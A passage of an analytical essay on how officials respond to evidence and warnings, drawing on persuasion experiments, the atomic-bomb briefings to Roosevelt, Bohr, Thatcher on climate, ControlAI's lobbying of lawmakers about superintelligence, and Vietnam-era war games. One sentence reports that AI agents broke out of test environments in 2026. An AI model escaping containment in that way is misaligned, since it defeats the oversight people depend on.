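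Participants gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. The difference in k was about 0.17 when the researchers allowed for some noise in the answers. It fell to 0.08, and was no longer statistically significant, when they kept only answers with a k between 0 and 1. Only 55% of answers fell in that range, so many participants were either using some other method or misunderstanding the task. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise a result was, though this finding is weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six studies, someone with both biases would think a programme about 9% more effective than an ideal reasoner would, and would be too sure of it.

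Officials who discount bad news would give a warning too little weight. Hjort and colleagues looked for this bias in Brazil and did not find it. Ignoring uncertainty could have the opposite effect. An official who looked only at the central estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, and ignored the wide ranges around them would treat a possible outcome as a predicted one.

### Danish councillors and unwelcome numbers

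The strongest evidence for motivated reasoning among politicians comes from Denmark. In November 2014 a group of political scientists invited all 2,445 of the country's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The researchers first asked whether public services were better in public or private hands, a long-standing dispute in Danish politics. Later they showed the councillors made-up figures for two suppliers, such as the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools, and asked which had performed better. In the school example, 84% of parents were satisfied at one school and 75% at the other, so there was one correct answer, but the councillors had to work out the percentages themselves.

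When the researchers called the suppliers A and B, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. When they labelled one supplier public and the other private, accuracy depended strongly on politics. Depending on the version, 84% to 98% of the councillors whose views the figures supported most answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views the figures contradicted most, which in some versions was worse than chance.

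More evidence did not reduce the bias, although the researchers had expected it to. They gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures on how well patients recovered after injuries, all favouring the same supplier. When the private supplier was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. The gap also grew when the public supplier was better, but that increase could be due to chance. The gap grew mainly because councillors who liked the result read the figures more accurately when they had more of them. Those who disliked the result did about as well as before, so extra evidence failed to win them over, but the experiment does not show that it drives them further away.

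In a related experiment, the researchers told some councillors that they would have to justify their answer to someone who disagreed. The same instruction seemed to reduce the bias among members of the public, but among politicians it increased the gap between welcome and unwelcome figures from 35 to 54 percentage points. Experienced councillors accounted for the effect. The researchers suggest that politicians learn on the job to defend positions because voters punish inconsistency. If that is right, a public hearing may be a poor place to change a politician's mind about AI.

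The councillors had nothing at stake, knew the figures were invented and could not answer "don't know". Some may have answered more out of loyalty to a side than from a careful reading of the figures. They might be more careful with figures about a real school, where a mistake would matter more.

### Expert agreement and strong evidence

American officials responded better when researchers told them the conclusion directly. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) surveyed 690 state and local policymakers, including some legislative staff, about needle exchanges for drug users, a ban on genetically modified food, and rent control. Some of them read a sentence stating what experts at several universities had concluded, such as that genetically modified foods are safe to eat.

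Officials who read the sentence moved towards the experts' position by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest shift, on needle exchanges, could be chance. Republicans and Democrats mostly moved by similar amounts, with rent control a partial exception. Economists concluded that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing, which suited Republicans. In one analysis in Lee's appendix, reading the sentence made Republicans about 21 percentage points more likely to side with the economists, and Democrats only about five. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reproduced the published results almost perfectly in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*. That makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show that other officials would respond the same way.

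The results may differ from Denmark's because the tasks were different. Councillors who had to calculate percentages could stop at the first answer that looked right, while Lee's officials only had to decide whether to believe a sentence. Even so, knowing more facts doesn't seem to reduce partisan disagreement. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) found that American officials were better informed than the public but just as divided along party lines about the facts.

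The quality of the evidence matters too. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which Daniel Bergan and colleagues showed 232 elected local officials real evidence about policies such as cash assistance and stand-your-ground laws. Evidence from several large studies raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while evidence from one small study or an anecdote barely changed it.

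People who warn of an intelligence explosion can't offer either of the things that worked in these two experiments, because AI researchers disagree about how likely such an explosion is and nobody can run several large studies of an event that has never happened.

### Large and small effects

Officials also have trouble telling a big effect from a small one. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, described hypothetical programmes to US federal employees and asked for the highest cost at which they would support each one. The programmes varied in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they affected the final goal or only a step towards it. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that helped to run the experiment in 2021, reports that 192 employees from 22 agencies took part (*Understanding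 and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*).

Officials' valuations of programmes had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, so doubling a programme's impact raised its stated value by only about 26%, and a tenfold increase slightly more than doubled it. Showing two programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, and giving the yearly cost per person affected raised it by 0.20. Neither of these simple aids added new facts, so officials probably responded weakly to impact in part because the calculation was difficult. They may also have had good reasons to value a programme beyond the number of people it reaches.

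If the same elasticity applied to dangers, officials would treat a danger a thousand times worse as only about ten times as important. This extrapolates a long way from school and health programmes, but it suggests that someone warning about AI could usefully compare the danger with a familiar one, such as a pandemic, in the same units. For an intelligence explosion, though, most of the numbers would be guesses.

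### Tests on AI risk

No published experiment appears to have tested whether evidence about an intelligence explosion changes what officials believe. The closest research is opinion surveys, which can show what officials think but not which arguments would change their minds. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers two survey rounds, in 2022 and 2023, and mentions only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. In that study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 690 local officials about uses of AI such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery.

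*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of 89 people, not officials, before and after they heard about the danger at a lecture event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This is weak evidence about persuasion in government, because the audience had chosen to come and already put the risk at about 50% on average. Without a comparison group, the researchers also can't tell whether the arguments caused the rise or whether people gave the answers they thought were expected.

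### The mayor and the minister

Suppose that a Brazilian mayor hears about the tax letters on the same day that a minister hears that AI could soon begin to improve itself. Both have to decide whether acting is worth the cost. In simple terms it is worth it if

C < p × L × e

where C is the cost of acting, p the chance that the problem occurs, L the loss if it does, and e the share of that loss that acting would prevent.

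The mayor knows or can estimate every term. Some residents certainly pay late or not at all, so p is close to 1. The presenter in Brazil estimated the gain from the letters at about 12%, based on several trials. Postage is cheap. About a third of other municipalities already send reminders, the extra money would arrive within the mayor's term, and the mayor could stop sending the letters if they failed. Mayors also trusted the association that organised the session, and it had nothing to gain from the letters.

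The minister has no trial to look at. *What policymakers want* (2026), an experiment on which programmes policymakers recommend, compares four kinds of evidence: a focus group, correlational data, a before-and-after comparison and a randomised experiment. The last three require something that has already happened, and an intelligence explosion hasn't. Its probability p is in dispute, the loss L could be anything up to human extinction, and nobody knows whether a pause in one country would prevent much of that loss. The minister can easily imagine, though, that a pause would lose investment and ground to China. If the minister acts and nothing happens, critics can call it a false alarm, and the minister can't prove that acting prevented a disaster. The minister will also have to defend the decision in public, the condition under which Danish politicians reasoned worst.

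So a minister can resist the warning without being more biased than the mayor, because the evidence is weaker and acting on it would demand more. But the same features also leave more room for bias, because a minister who dislikes the conclusion can assign it a low probability and nobody can show that the estimate is wrong.

The comparison also suggests that officials are more likely to act on evidence when the request is small. A rule requiring companies to report how much of their research AI has taken over is much closer in size to the tax letter than a pause is. It would be fairly cheap, reversible, and useful even if progress stayed steady, which may help explain why 35 members of the US House agreed to ask for similar monitoring. The experiments don't test this directly, since none offered the same officials both a cheap and an expensive response to the same warning.

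### From local officials to heads of government

Hjort and colleagues compare Brazilian mayors to heads of state because voters elect them directly and they have wide powers over policy. The mayors have similar freedom to act on a research finding. But those in the tax experiment ran municipalities of 5,000 to 100,000 people. They had no intelligence agencies, and they did not have to consider rival powers or an industry worth trillions of dollars.

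The experiments also tested policies that officials could try, measure and abandon. With a rare danger, leaders may get no feedback until it is too late to use it. If the danger is unprecedented, researchers have no correct answer to compare with a leader's judgement. There are too few presidents and prime ministers for a large randomised trial, and they would be unlikely to agree to one.

Heads of government seldom read a study alone on a tablet, as the Brazilian officials did. Vivalt and Coville note that senior policymakers often have no time for research and may rely on briefings from people like those in their sample. An adviser's bias could therefore affect which evidence a leader hears and how certain it sounds.

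## Have private briefings changed how governments see a technology?

A private briefing can change what a government does about a technology. In October 1939, an adviser met President Franklin Roosevelt to discuss the possibility of an atomic bomb. Roosevelt then set up a committee, and the government provided $6,000 for experiments. After a second meeting with an adviser, in October 1941, he authorised the research that grew into the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. Enough letters and memoranda survive to compare the two briefings. Scientists who later briefed leaders on how to avoid a nuclear arms race had much less success. The campaigners who now brief politicians about superintelligence have collected many signatures but secured few government decisions.

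### Einstein's letter and the Uranium Committee

At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that each split might release particles that split further atoms, in a chain reaction. He wanted to warn President Roosevelt by letter and enlisted Albert Einstein to sign it, because Einstein's name would carry more weight. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein also helped write the letter and decide how to get it to the president.

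Einstein (1939) wrote in *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium might soon be possible and could conceivably lead to a new type of bomb. He thought that one bomb, carried by boat and exploded in a port, might destroy the whole port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He gave no weight, cost or date. His evidence about Germany was circumstantial. He understood that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and he noted that a senior German official's son worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. He suggested that the government keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help to find private money for research.

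Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October, ten weeks after its date. The delay was partly due to the outbreak of war in Europe. Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, replied eight days later that he had found the material "of such import" that he had convened a board. It met on 21 October under Lyman Briggs, the head of the Bureau of Standards, with one officer each from the army and the navy. The $6,000 in funding that followed was a cautious first step, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Edward Teller, a physicist at the meeting, later recalled that he had asked for that amount, mainly to buy graphite for an experiment, and that his friends never forgave him for requesting so little. The Nuclear Museum reports that the board gained momentum only in April 1940, when it learned that the Berlin institute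 had a large uranium programme.

Roosevelt responded to Einstein's 1939 letter within days and gave the physicists roughly what they had asked for, but they hadn't given him any reason to do more. The letter is often described as either the start of the Manhattan Project or a failure, and neither description is quite right.

### A critical mass, a cost and a schedule

In March 1940 two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, considered a bomb made only of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. They calculated that about 600 grams would be enough to sustain a chain reaction. Most physicists had been thinking of tonnes of ordinary uranium. In a short memorandum they estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would be as powerful as several thousand tons of dynamite, outlined a way to separate the uranium-235, and warned that the radiation would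 kill civilians. They thought the only defence was to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb, so they urged Britain to begin work on one.

Frisch was officially an enemy alien, so he could not work on secret projects such as radar. But Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, took the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's main committee on the science of air warfare. Within weeks, officials assembled a group of physicists, later code-named the MAUD Committee, to check the idea.

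The committee's members wrote that they had begun with more scepticism than belief. In July 1941 they reported that a bomb was practicable and would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235. They estimated that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

Most of these numbers were wrong. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, some 80 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. The first atomic explosion didn't happen until July 1945, and the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. But even the true critical mass is light enough for an aircraft to carry, so the errors didn't change the main conclusion. Officials could also have the estimates checked, because other physicists could measure how readily uranium-235 splits and redo the calculation.

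A nuclear chain reaction grows only if each split atom causes, on average, more than one other to split. Similarly, an intelligence explosion requires *r*, the returns to research effort, to be above 1. But nobody can measure *r* in a laboratory, so people who brief ministers about AI have no figure comparable to the 600-gram estimate of critical mass.

### Bush's briefing of October 1941

The British findings reached Washington in the summer of 1941 but had no effect at first. Oliphant flew to the United States in August and found that Briggs had put the committee's papers in his safe. He then pressed American physicists to act, and in September they won over James Conant, who had wanted to shelve uranium work until after the war. Conant was deputy to Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's war research. After the physicists showed him plans for a definite weapon, Conant told them, "If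 such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first" (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward*, 2014).

Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he summarised the British findings, discussed the cost and duration of a project, and stressed the uncertainties. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development. Bush was to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, then report back. In November a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton confirmed the main British conclusion. It estimated a critical mass of 2 to 100 kilograms and a cost of $50–100 million for separating the uranium.

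Roosevelt gave written approval on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Bush sent him a progress report on 9 March (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942), and Roosevelt answered two days later that time was "very much of the essence" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). In June he approved building production plants. Roosevelt therefore approved the full programme in a series of decisions over eight months, and had agreed only to the first in October 1941.

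| | Einstein and Szilard, 1939 | Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | MAUD Committee and Bush, 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | A possible bomb, perhaps too heavy to fly | Critical mass, explosive power, a method | Critical mass, cost, completion date |
| Messenger | A famous physicist, through an informal adviser | Two refugees, through a professor with official contacts | The head of war research |
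| Requested decision | Contact with physicists, ore, help with funding | An official start on the work | Research first, production later |
| Wartime pressure | US neutral, war in Europe | Britain at war | US neutral until December, but arming |
| Response | A small committee and $6,000 | An expert committee within weeks | Urgent research, then a full programme |

All four conditions were more favourable in 1941 than in 1939, so comparing the two years can't show which mattered most. The war is the obvious alternative to the message as an explanation. The attack on Pearl Harbor can't explain Roosevelt's first decision, which came two months earlier, but it probably explains why money became so easy to get afterwards.

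In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Germany was fighting a world war and Speer had money to spend, but Heisenberg could not promise a bomb in time to affect the war, and Speer recalled in his memoirs that the physicists had asked for surprisingly little. The programme stayed small. Speer had reasons to present himself well, but his account gives some support to the idea that wartime pressure was not enough to produce a large programme without a schedule and a substantial request.

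Roosevelt was also one of the last people anyone had to persuade. The British figures had already convinced the sceptics on the MAUD Committee, and then Conant, before Bush took them to the president. Briggs had held the same figures for weeks without passing them on.

### Bohr and Churchill, and the Franck Report

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had done much to explain fission, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned how far work on the atomic bomb had progressed. He thought the Soviet Union would soon build one too. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell Stalin about the project before they used the bomb, while there was still some chance of agreeing on international control.

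Bohr met Winston Churchill in London on 16 May 1944. The meeting lasted about half an hour, and Churchill spent part of it arguing with his own scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. When Bohr asked if he might write to him, Churchill replied that he would be honoured, as long as the letter was not about politics. Roosevelt gave Bohr a friendlier hearing in August. But in September the two leaders signed a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, rejecting the idea of telling the world about the bomb and calling for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

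Bohr had unquestioned scientific standing, access to both Roosevelt and Churchill, and a specific request. But he was asking them to give up a secret they regarded as a great advantage, and to trust Stalin, to prevent a danger that was years away. Churchill could refuse that without knowing any more physics. Even Bush had little influence on this subject. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he complained that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill about post-war atomic relations without the advice of the American group, and had thought the matter "only part way through".

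A year later, scientists who worked on the bomb in Chicago tried again. A committee of seven under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, finished a report on 11 June 1945. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Compton left it with Stimson's office, with a note pointing out that the report had left out the lives that a quick end to the war might save. On 16 June, a panel of four senior scientists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. It isn't clear that Stimson read the report, and there is no good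 evidence that President Truman ever saw it.

Franck's group, unlike Bohr, never reached a decision-maker, so its failure is weaker evidence of how leaders reason than his. Both Bohr and Franck wanted leaders to show restraint during the war, while Bush had offered Roosevelt a way to win it. People who ask a government to slow down AI during a race with China are in a position much closer to Bohr's than to Bush's.

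### Margaret Thatcher and climate change

Margaret Thatcher's turn to climate change is a peacetime case. The British prime minister could follow the science herself, having studied chemistry at Oxford and worked as a research chemist. On 27 September 1988 she told the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, that humanity might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet", a kind of warning few heads of government had given before.

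Crispin Tickell, a diplomat who by 1988 was Britain's ambassador to the United Nations, receives much of the credit. He had published a book on climate change and world affairs in 1977, after a year of study at Harvard, and he encouraged Thatcher to take up the subject. She worked on the speech with George Guise, a science adviser in Downing Street. She does not seem to have been following public demand. She recalled in her memoirs that television companies did not send crews, and the Green Party's surge in the European elections came nine months later.

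She then held a seminar for ministers and scientists in 1989, spoke to the UN General Assembly that November, and opened the Hadley Centre for climate research in 1990. That year she offered to bring Britain's carbon dioxide emissions back to their 1990 level by 2005 if other countries did their share.

Thatcher's scientific training probably made her easier to brief, but she is the only British prime minister to have had a chemistry degree, so nobody can separate its effect from Tickell's or from that of her politics. She favoured nuclear power and had defeated the coal miners' union in 1985, so a warning about coal smoke suited her politically. British scientists' discovery of the ozone hole had also shown her that industry could damage the atmosphere. Her conviction did not last. In *Statecraft* (2002), she called climate change a marvellous excuse for "supra-national socialism". By then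 campaigners were linking the problem to regulation and international controls, which she had always disliked.

### ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has run the largest known effort to brief politicians about it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She first looked for politicians interested in AI, then found that writing to strangers worked better than she had expected. Many accepted a 45-minute briefing because neither they nor their staff had time to study the subject.

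García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the people she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI. One assumed that a company's board would stop any project that posed unacceptable risks. She found that if she just told people AI could cause human extinction, she had to convince them on her own authority. So she showed them a 2023 statement to that effect and its list of signatories, which included Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies. Szilard had used Einstein's name in much the same way.

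One in three of the lawmakers then agreed to publicly support ControlAI's campaign statement. The statement repeats the warning about extinction, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the British government to introduce the binding rules it has promised for the most powerful AI. Labour MPs who signed were therefore asking their own party's government to follow its existing policy. Signing the statement, like supporting a ban, is not evidence that a lawmaker expects an intelligence explosion.

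By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's supporters had grown to 125, 93 of them at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. About three full-time staff did the work. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that by August the group had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and had over 30 supporters in Canada.

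Some supporters, including Alex Sobel, the MP behind the proposed ban on superintelligence, have gone further than signing. In March 2026 he and a cross-party group tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. This would settle in advance who may order a halt, so it counts as planning in the sense used here, but the House had not considered the amendment by early May. Stan reported that fifteen former ministers were among those who signed the September letter supporting Sobel's ban, and ControlAI published it.

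### Briefings in Washington

Congress has good reason to want outside briefings. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that the staff of Congress's own research and audit bodies had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Both safety campaigners and industry lobbyists now provide such briefings. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes lobbyists bringing slides and briefing papers to members and their staff. In Britain, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

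Campaigners have been meeting congressional staff since at least 2023. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings that one of them held in May and June of that year. That summer the Senate organised three briefings, ending with what the Senate AI Working Group called the first classified briefing on AI for all senators. Josh Hawley complained at the time that there had been "a lot of talk" and called for action, according to LAist, and he was still holding hearings on AI three years later.

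Staff at the nonprofit MIRI give a less optimistic account than ControlAI in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On visits to Washington, they often meet policymakers who think AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry expect regulation to solve the problem. A policy adviser they know said in June 2025 that Congress mostly did not believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence.

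Both groups think politicians mainly lack information. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call a lack of basic awareness the main obstacle to an international ban, and report that a single honest conversation is often enough to win someone over. That is plausible for a backbencher who has never heard of the subject, but less so for heads of government. Churchill understood what Bohr was asking, and David Sacks could summarise the theory of self-improving AI before dismissing it. A commenter on ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* made a similar objection, distinguishing mistake theory, in which people disagree because some of them are wrong, from conflict theory, in which they disagree because their interests differ.

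### Campaigners who count their own successes

ControlAI's report for 2025 gives a success rate of about one in two, up from one in three. lgonza puts the figure at 48.5% and explains that it covers only politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 of the 125 supporters must have come by another route, such as email.

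A more basic problem with the rate is that lawmakers chose whether to come. Those who accept a meeting about extinction from AI are probably more worried or more curious than those who ignore the email, so the same briefing might persuade far fewer of the rest. We also don't know how many signatories would have spoken out anyway. AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* links the new attention in Congress to incidents like these. A politician who was briefed in March and gave a speech in September, for example, may have been reacting to the news rather than to the briefing.

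Miotti and colleagues also count the public declarations about extinction or superintelligence that lawmakers make after a briefing, and they had recorded 21 in Britain. They argue that hard numbers stop staff from fooling themselves about their progress. They are partly right, but a declaration made after a briefing may not have resulted from it. lgonza's comparison with eight other British campaigns also has weaknesses. It comes from members of a group that, as they disclose, collaborates with ControlAI, and they chose campaigns that were already well known and fairly successful.

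Lists of quotations are even weaker evidence. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers its question with remarks by American politicians who appear to take the danger seriously. One is by Donald Trump, who spoke on a 2024 podcast about people who say that AI "takes over the human race", a fear he called a hoax two years later.

### What a controlled test would look like

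ControlAI could have tested its method with little extra work. It was writing to strangers and did not have time to meet them all at once, so it could have randomly chosen whom to approach in the first year and whom in the second. Researchers who did not know who had been invited could then have searched the parliamentary record for speeches, questions and votes on advanced AI. The comparison would be between everyone invited, including those who refused a meeting, and everyone not yet invited, because leaving out the refusals would bring back the selection problem.

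Suppose that 5% of MPs would raise the subject in a given year without any briefing, that attending one adds ten percentage points, and that 38% of those invited attend, as in the Brazilian tax experiment. The expected difference between the two groups is then

0.38 × 10 = 3.8 percentage points

A trial covering the whole House of Commons would detect the effect only about half the time, because with 325 MPs in each group the standard error is about two points. Adding the House of Lords would raise the chance to about 80%. MPs also talk to one another, and ControlAI asks them for introductions to colleagues, which would make the groups more alike and the effect harder to detect.

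A larger trial could vary who briefs lawmakers (a campaigner or an official) and what the briefer requests (a reporting rule or a ban). Another group of lawmakers could have a meeting on an unrelated subject, to check whether the attention alone makes people agreeable.

Political scientists have run simpler trials in American state legislatures. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Adam Zelizer (2018) found that legislators were more likely to cosponsor a bill if legislative staff had briefed them on it. But *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Zelizer and two colleagues, found no effect from lobbying by advocates in four experiments. The messenger might explain the difference, though the bills and legislatures differed too.

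### Features of the briefings that worked

Governments acted after warnings from Frisch and Peierls, from Bush and from Tickell. In each case, someone officials already trusted delivered the message, even when the idea came from outsiders. Each also offered a first step that a leader could take without giving up anything important, whether a committee of physicists, a period of research or a speech. The action also fitted an aim the leader already had. Precise figures were central to the fission cases but much less so to Thatcher's, so they may matter most when the next step is expensive.

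These three cases involve only two technologies, and historians remember them because the briefings led to action. Leaders have presumably heard many well-prepared briefings from trusted officials and then done nothing, and few people have written about those. Governments that acted on a briefing did not necessarily act wisely, since the fission warnings also began an arms race.

The recent briefing most like Bush's is the one the AI Security Institute gave Burnham in November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office said the briefing helped shape his view. ControlAI had briefed Downing Street by May, before Burnham took office. Like Bush, the institute's directors spoke for an official body with technical staff and stressed their uncertainty. But they could not give Burnham a threshold that other scientists had checked or a date by which AI would cross it.

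## Do war games and scenario exercises change minds?

War games and scenario exercises make officials respond to an imagined danger rather than just hear about one in a briefing. Some players have changed their minds as a result. It is much harder to show that an exercise changed a government's policy, because the best candidates took place around the same time as real attacks or wider political shifts that could explain the change just as well. Few people inside government are known to have played in exercises on advanced AI, and nobody appears to have published measurements of players' beliefs before and after.

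### From scenario to review

An exercise starts with a scenario describing an imagined crisis and how it began. Organisers give the players roles, such as president, company head or rival state. The players decide what to do, and umpires work out the consequences using rules, dice or their own judgement. The umpires announce the results and new information, and the players decide again, often under a time limit. Afterwards everyone discusses what they did and why, and the organisers write a report.

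*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sizes of exercise. A decision game takes an hour or two and may consist only of a prompt and questions. A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which participants play decision-makers in an unfolding crisis, and their choices usually affect what happens next. A full-scale war game can last more than a week and take a year to prepare.

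There are good reasons to think an exercise might persuade someone whom a report would not. Players see the results of their own decisions, so they can't blame a bad outcome entirely on whoever designed the exercise. They may also have to argue for an opponent. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team that designs games for policymakers, lists seeing another perspective among the benefits, along with the chance to make mistakes when little is at stake. Jervis thought leaders explain away bad news one piece at a time, which is harder to do when an exercise fits months of events into an afternoon. Most exercises are also private. Danish councillors interpreted unwelcome figures less accurately when they expected to defend their answers, so a minister might think more freely without an audience, though nobody seems to have tested this.

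A vivid story can also persuade people too much. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and then break off relations with the United States, or the United States with it. The second scenario includes the first, so it cannot be more likely, but the forecasters gave it a probability about three times as high. Every exercise is a chain of specific events, so players may leave thinking the whole chain is more likely than it is.

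### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the SIGMA games from 1962 to 1967 to explore what would happen if the United States fought in Vietnam. SIGMA I-64 took place from 6 to 9 April 1964, and most of the Johnson administration's senior officials took part, according to an editors' note to Smith's *Memorandum for the Record of the White House Daily Staff Meeting*. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* records that the game had three teams of about 15 players and two moves, and that the umpires were free to judge the results.

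Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the games' results hardly varied, even when the scenario, rules and players changed. The American team bombed North Vietnam, the North kept fighting, and the war became long and unpopular. In one 1964 game, General Earle Wheeler, the army's chief of staff, led the team playing North Vietnam. He responded to the bombing by sending more troops south (Kempster, 1985, *1964 U.S. WAR GAME AN ACCURATE FORECAST OF FAILURE IN VIETNAM*). The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates the real bombing campaign began and Marines landed at Da Nang.

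The games changed some minds. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, wrote that they had lost confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. But General Curtis LeMay of the air force, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the defence secretary Robert McNamara dismissed the games as biased or useless. One complaint was that the umpires gave too little weight to air power. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson, but Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led the study that included the 1964 game, thought the president had probably read them.

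The president already had doubts about bombing. In December 1964 he cabled his ambassador in Saigon: "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air". Officials had also heard the same warning outside the games. That November, intelligence officers advising a White House working group wrote that bombing would have little effect on most North Vietnamese, who lived in largely self-sufficient villages. According to the CIA's history of the period, the president's senior advisers did not mention this to him when they reported on the group's progress. So the game format was probably not the reason the games failed.

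Robert Johnson's explanation was that policymakers felt they had no alternative. They would not accept a negotiated settlement likely to hand South Vietnam to the Communists, and his committee could not suggest another strategy that would save the country. The successful briefings on fission gave leaders something to do next, whereas SIGMA mostly gave them reasons to think their plan would fail.

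McCone's case shows that a player can learn a lesson and still draw an unexpected conclusion from it. By April 1965 he was arguing that limited bombing would leave American troops stuck in a war they could not win, which was close to what the games had shown. He therefore wanted much heavier bombing. Clark Clifford, another adviser, read McCone's argument and concluded that the United States should not escalate at all.

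Later games may have come too late to influence decisions. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* describes a game for mid-ranking officers and officials from 26 to 30 July 1965, followed by a video summary for their seniors to discuss. On 28 July, during the game, President Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam to 125,000.

### Ivy League and Ronald Reagan

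In the Ivy League exercise of March 1982, the American government rehearsed how it would fight and survive a nuclear war. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, so that Ronald Reagan would not reveal how he might act in a real crisis. Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, played the vice president. Reagan watched part of the exercise and was due to join a telephone call on the last day. A few days earlier, officers had briefed him on the real war plan and told him that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*.

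Thomas Reed, the White House aide who arranged Reagan's part in the exercise, recalled in his memoirs that the president watched red dots spread across a map of the United States as missiles landed. Reed had no doubt that Reagan then understood what a Soviet attack would be like. A CIA review of *The Brink*, a book about the period, also says the exercise gave him a "true appreciation" of nuclear matters, though it mistakes Rogers for a general. But researchers at the National Security Archive say that nobody knows what Reagan thought of the exercise, and that he had feared nuclear weapons for years before it.

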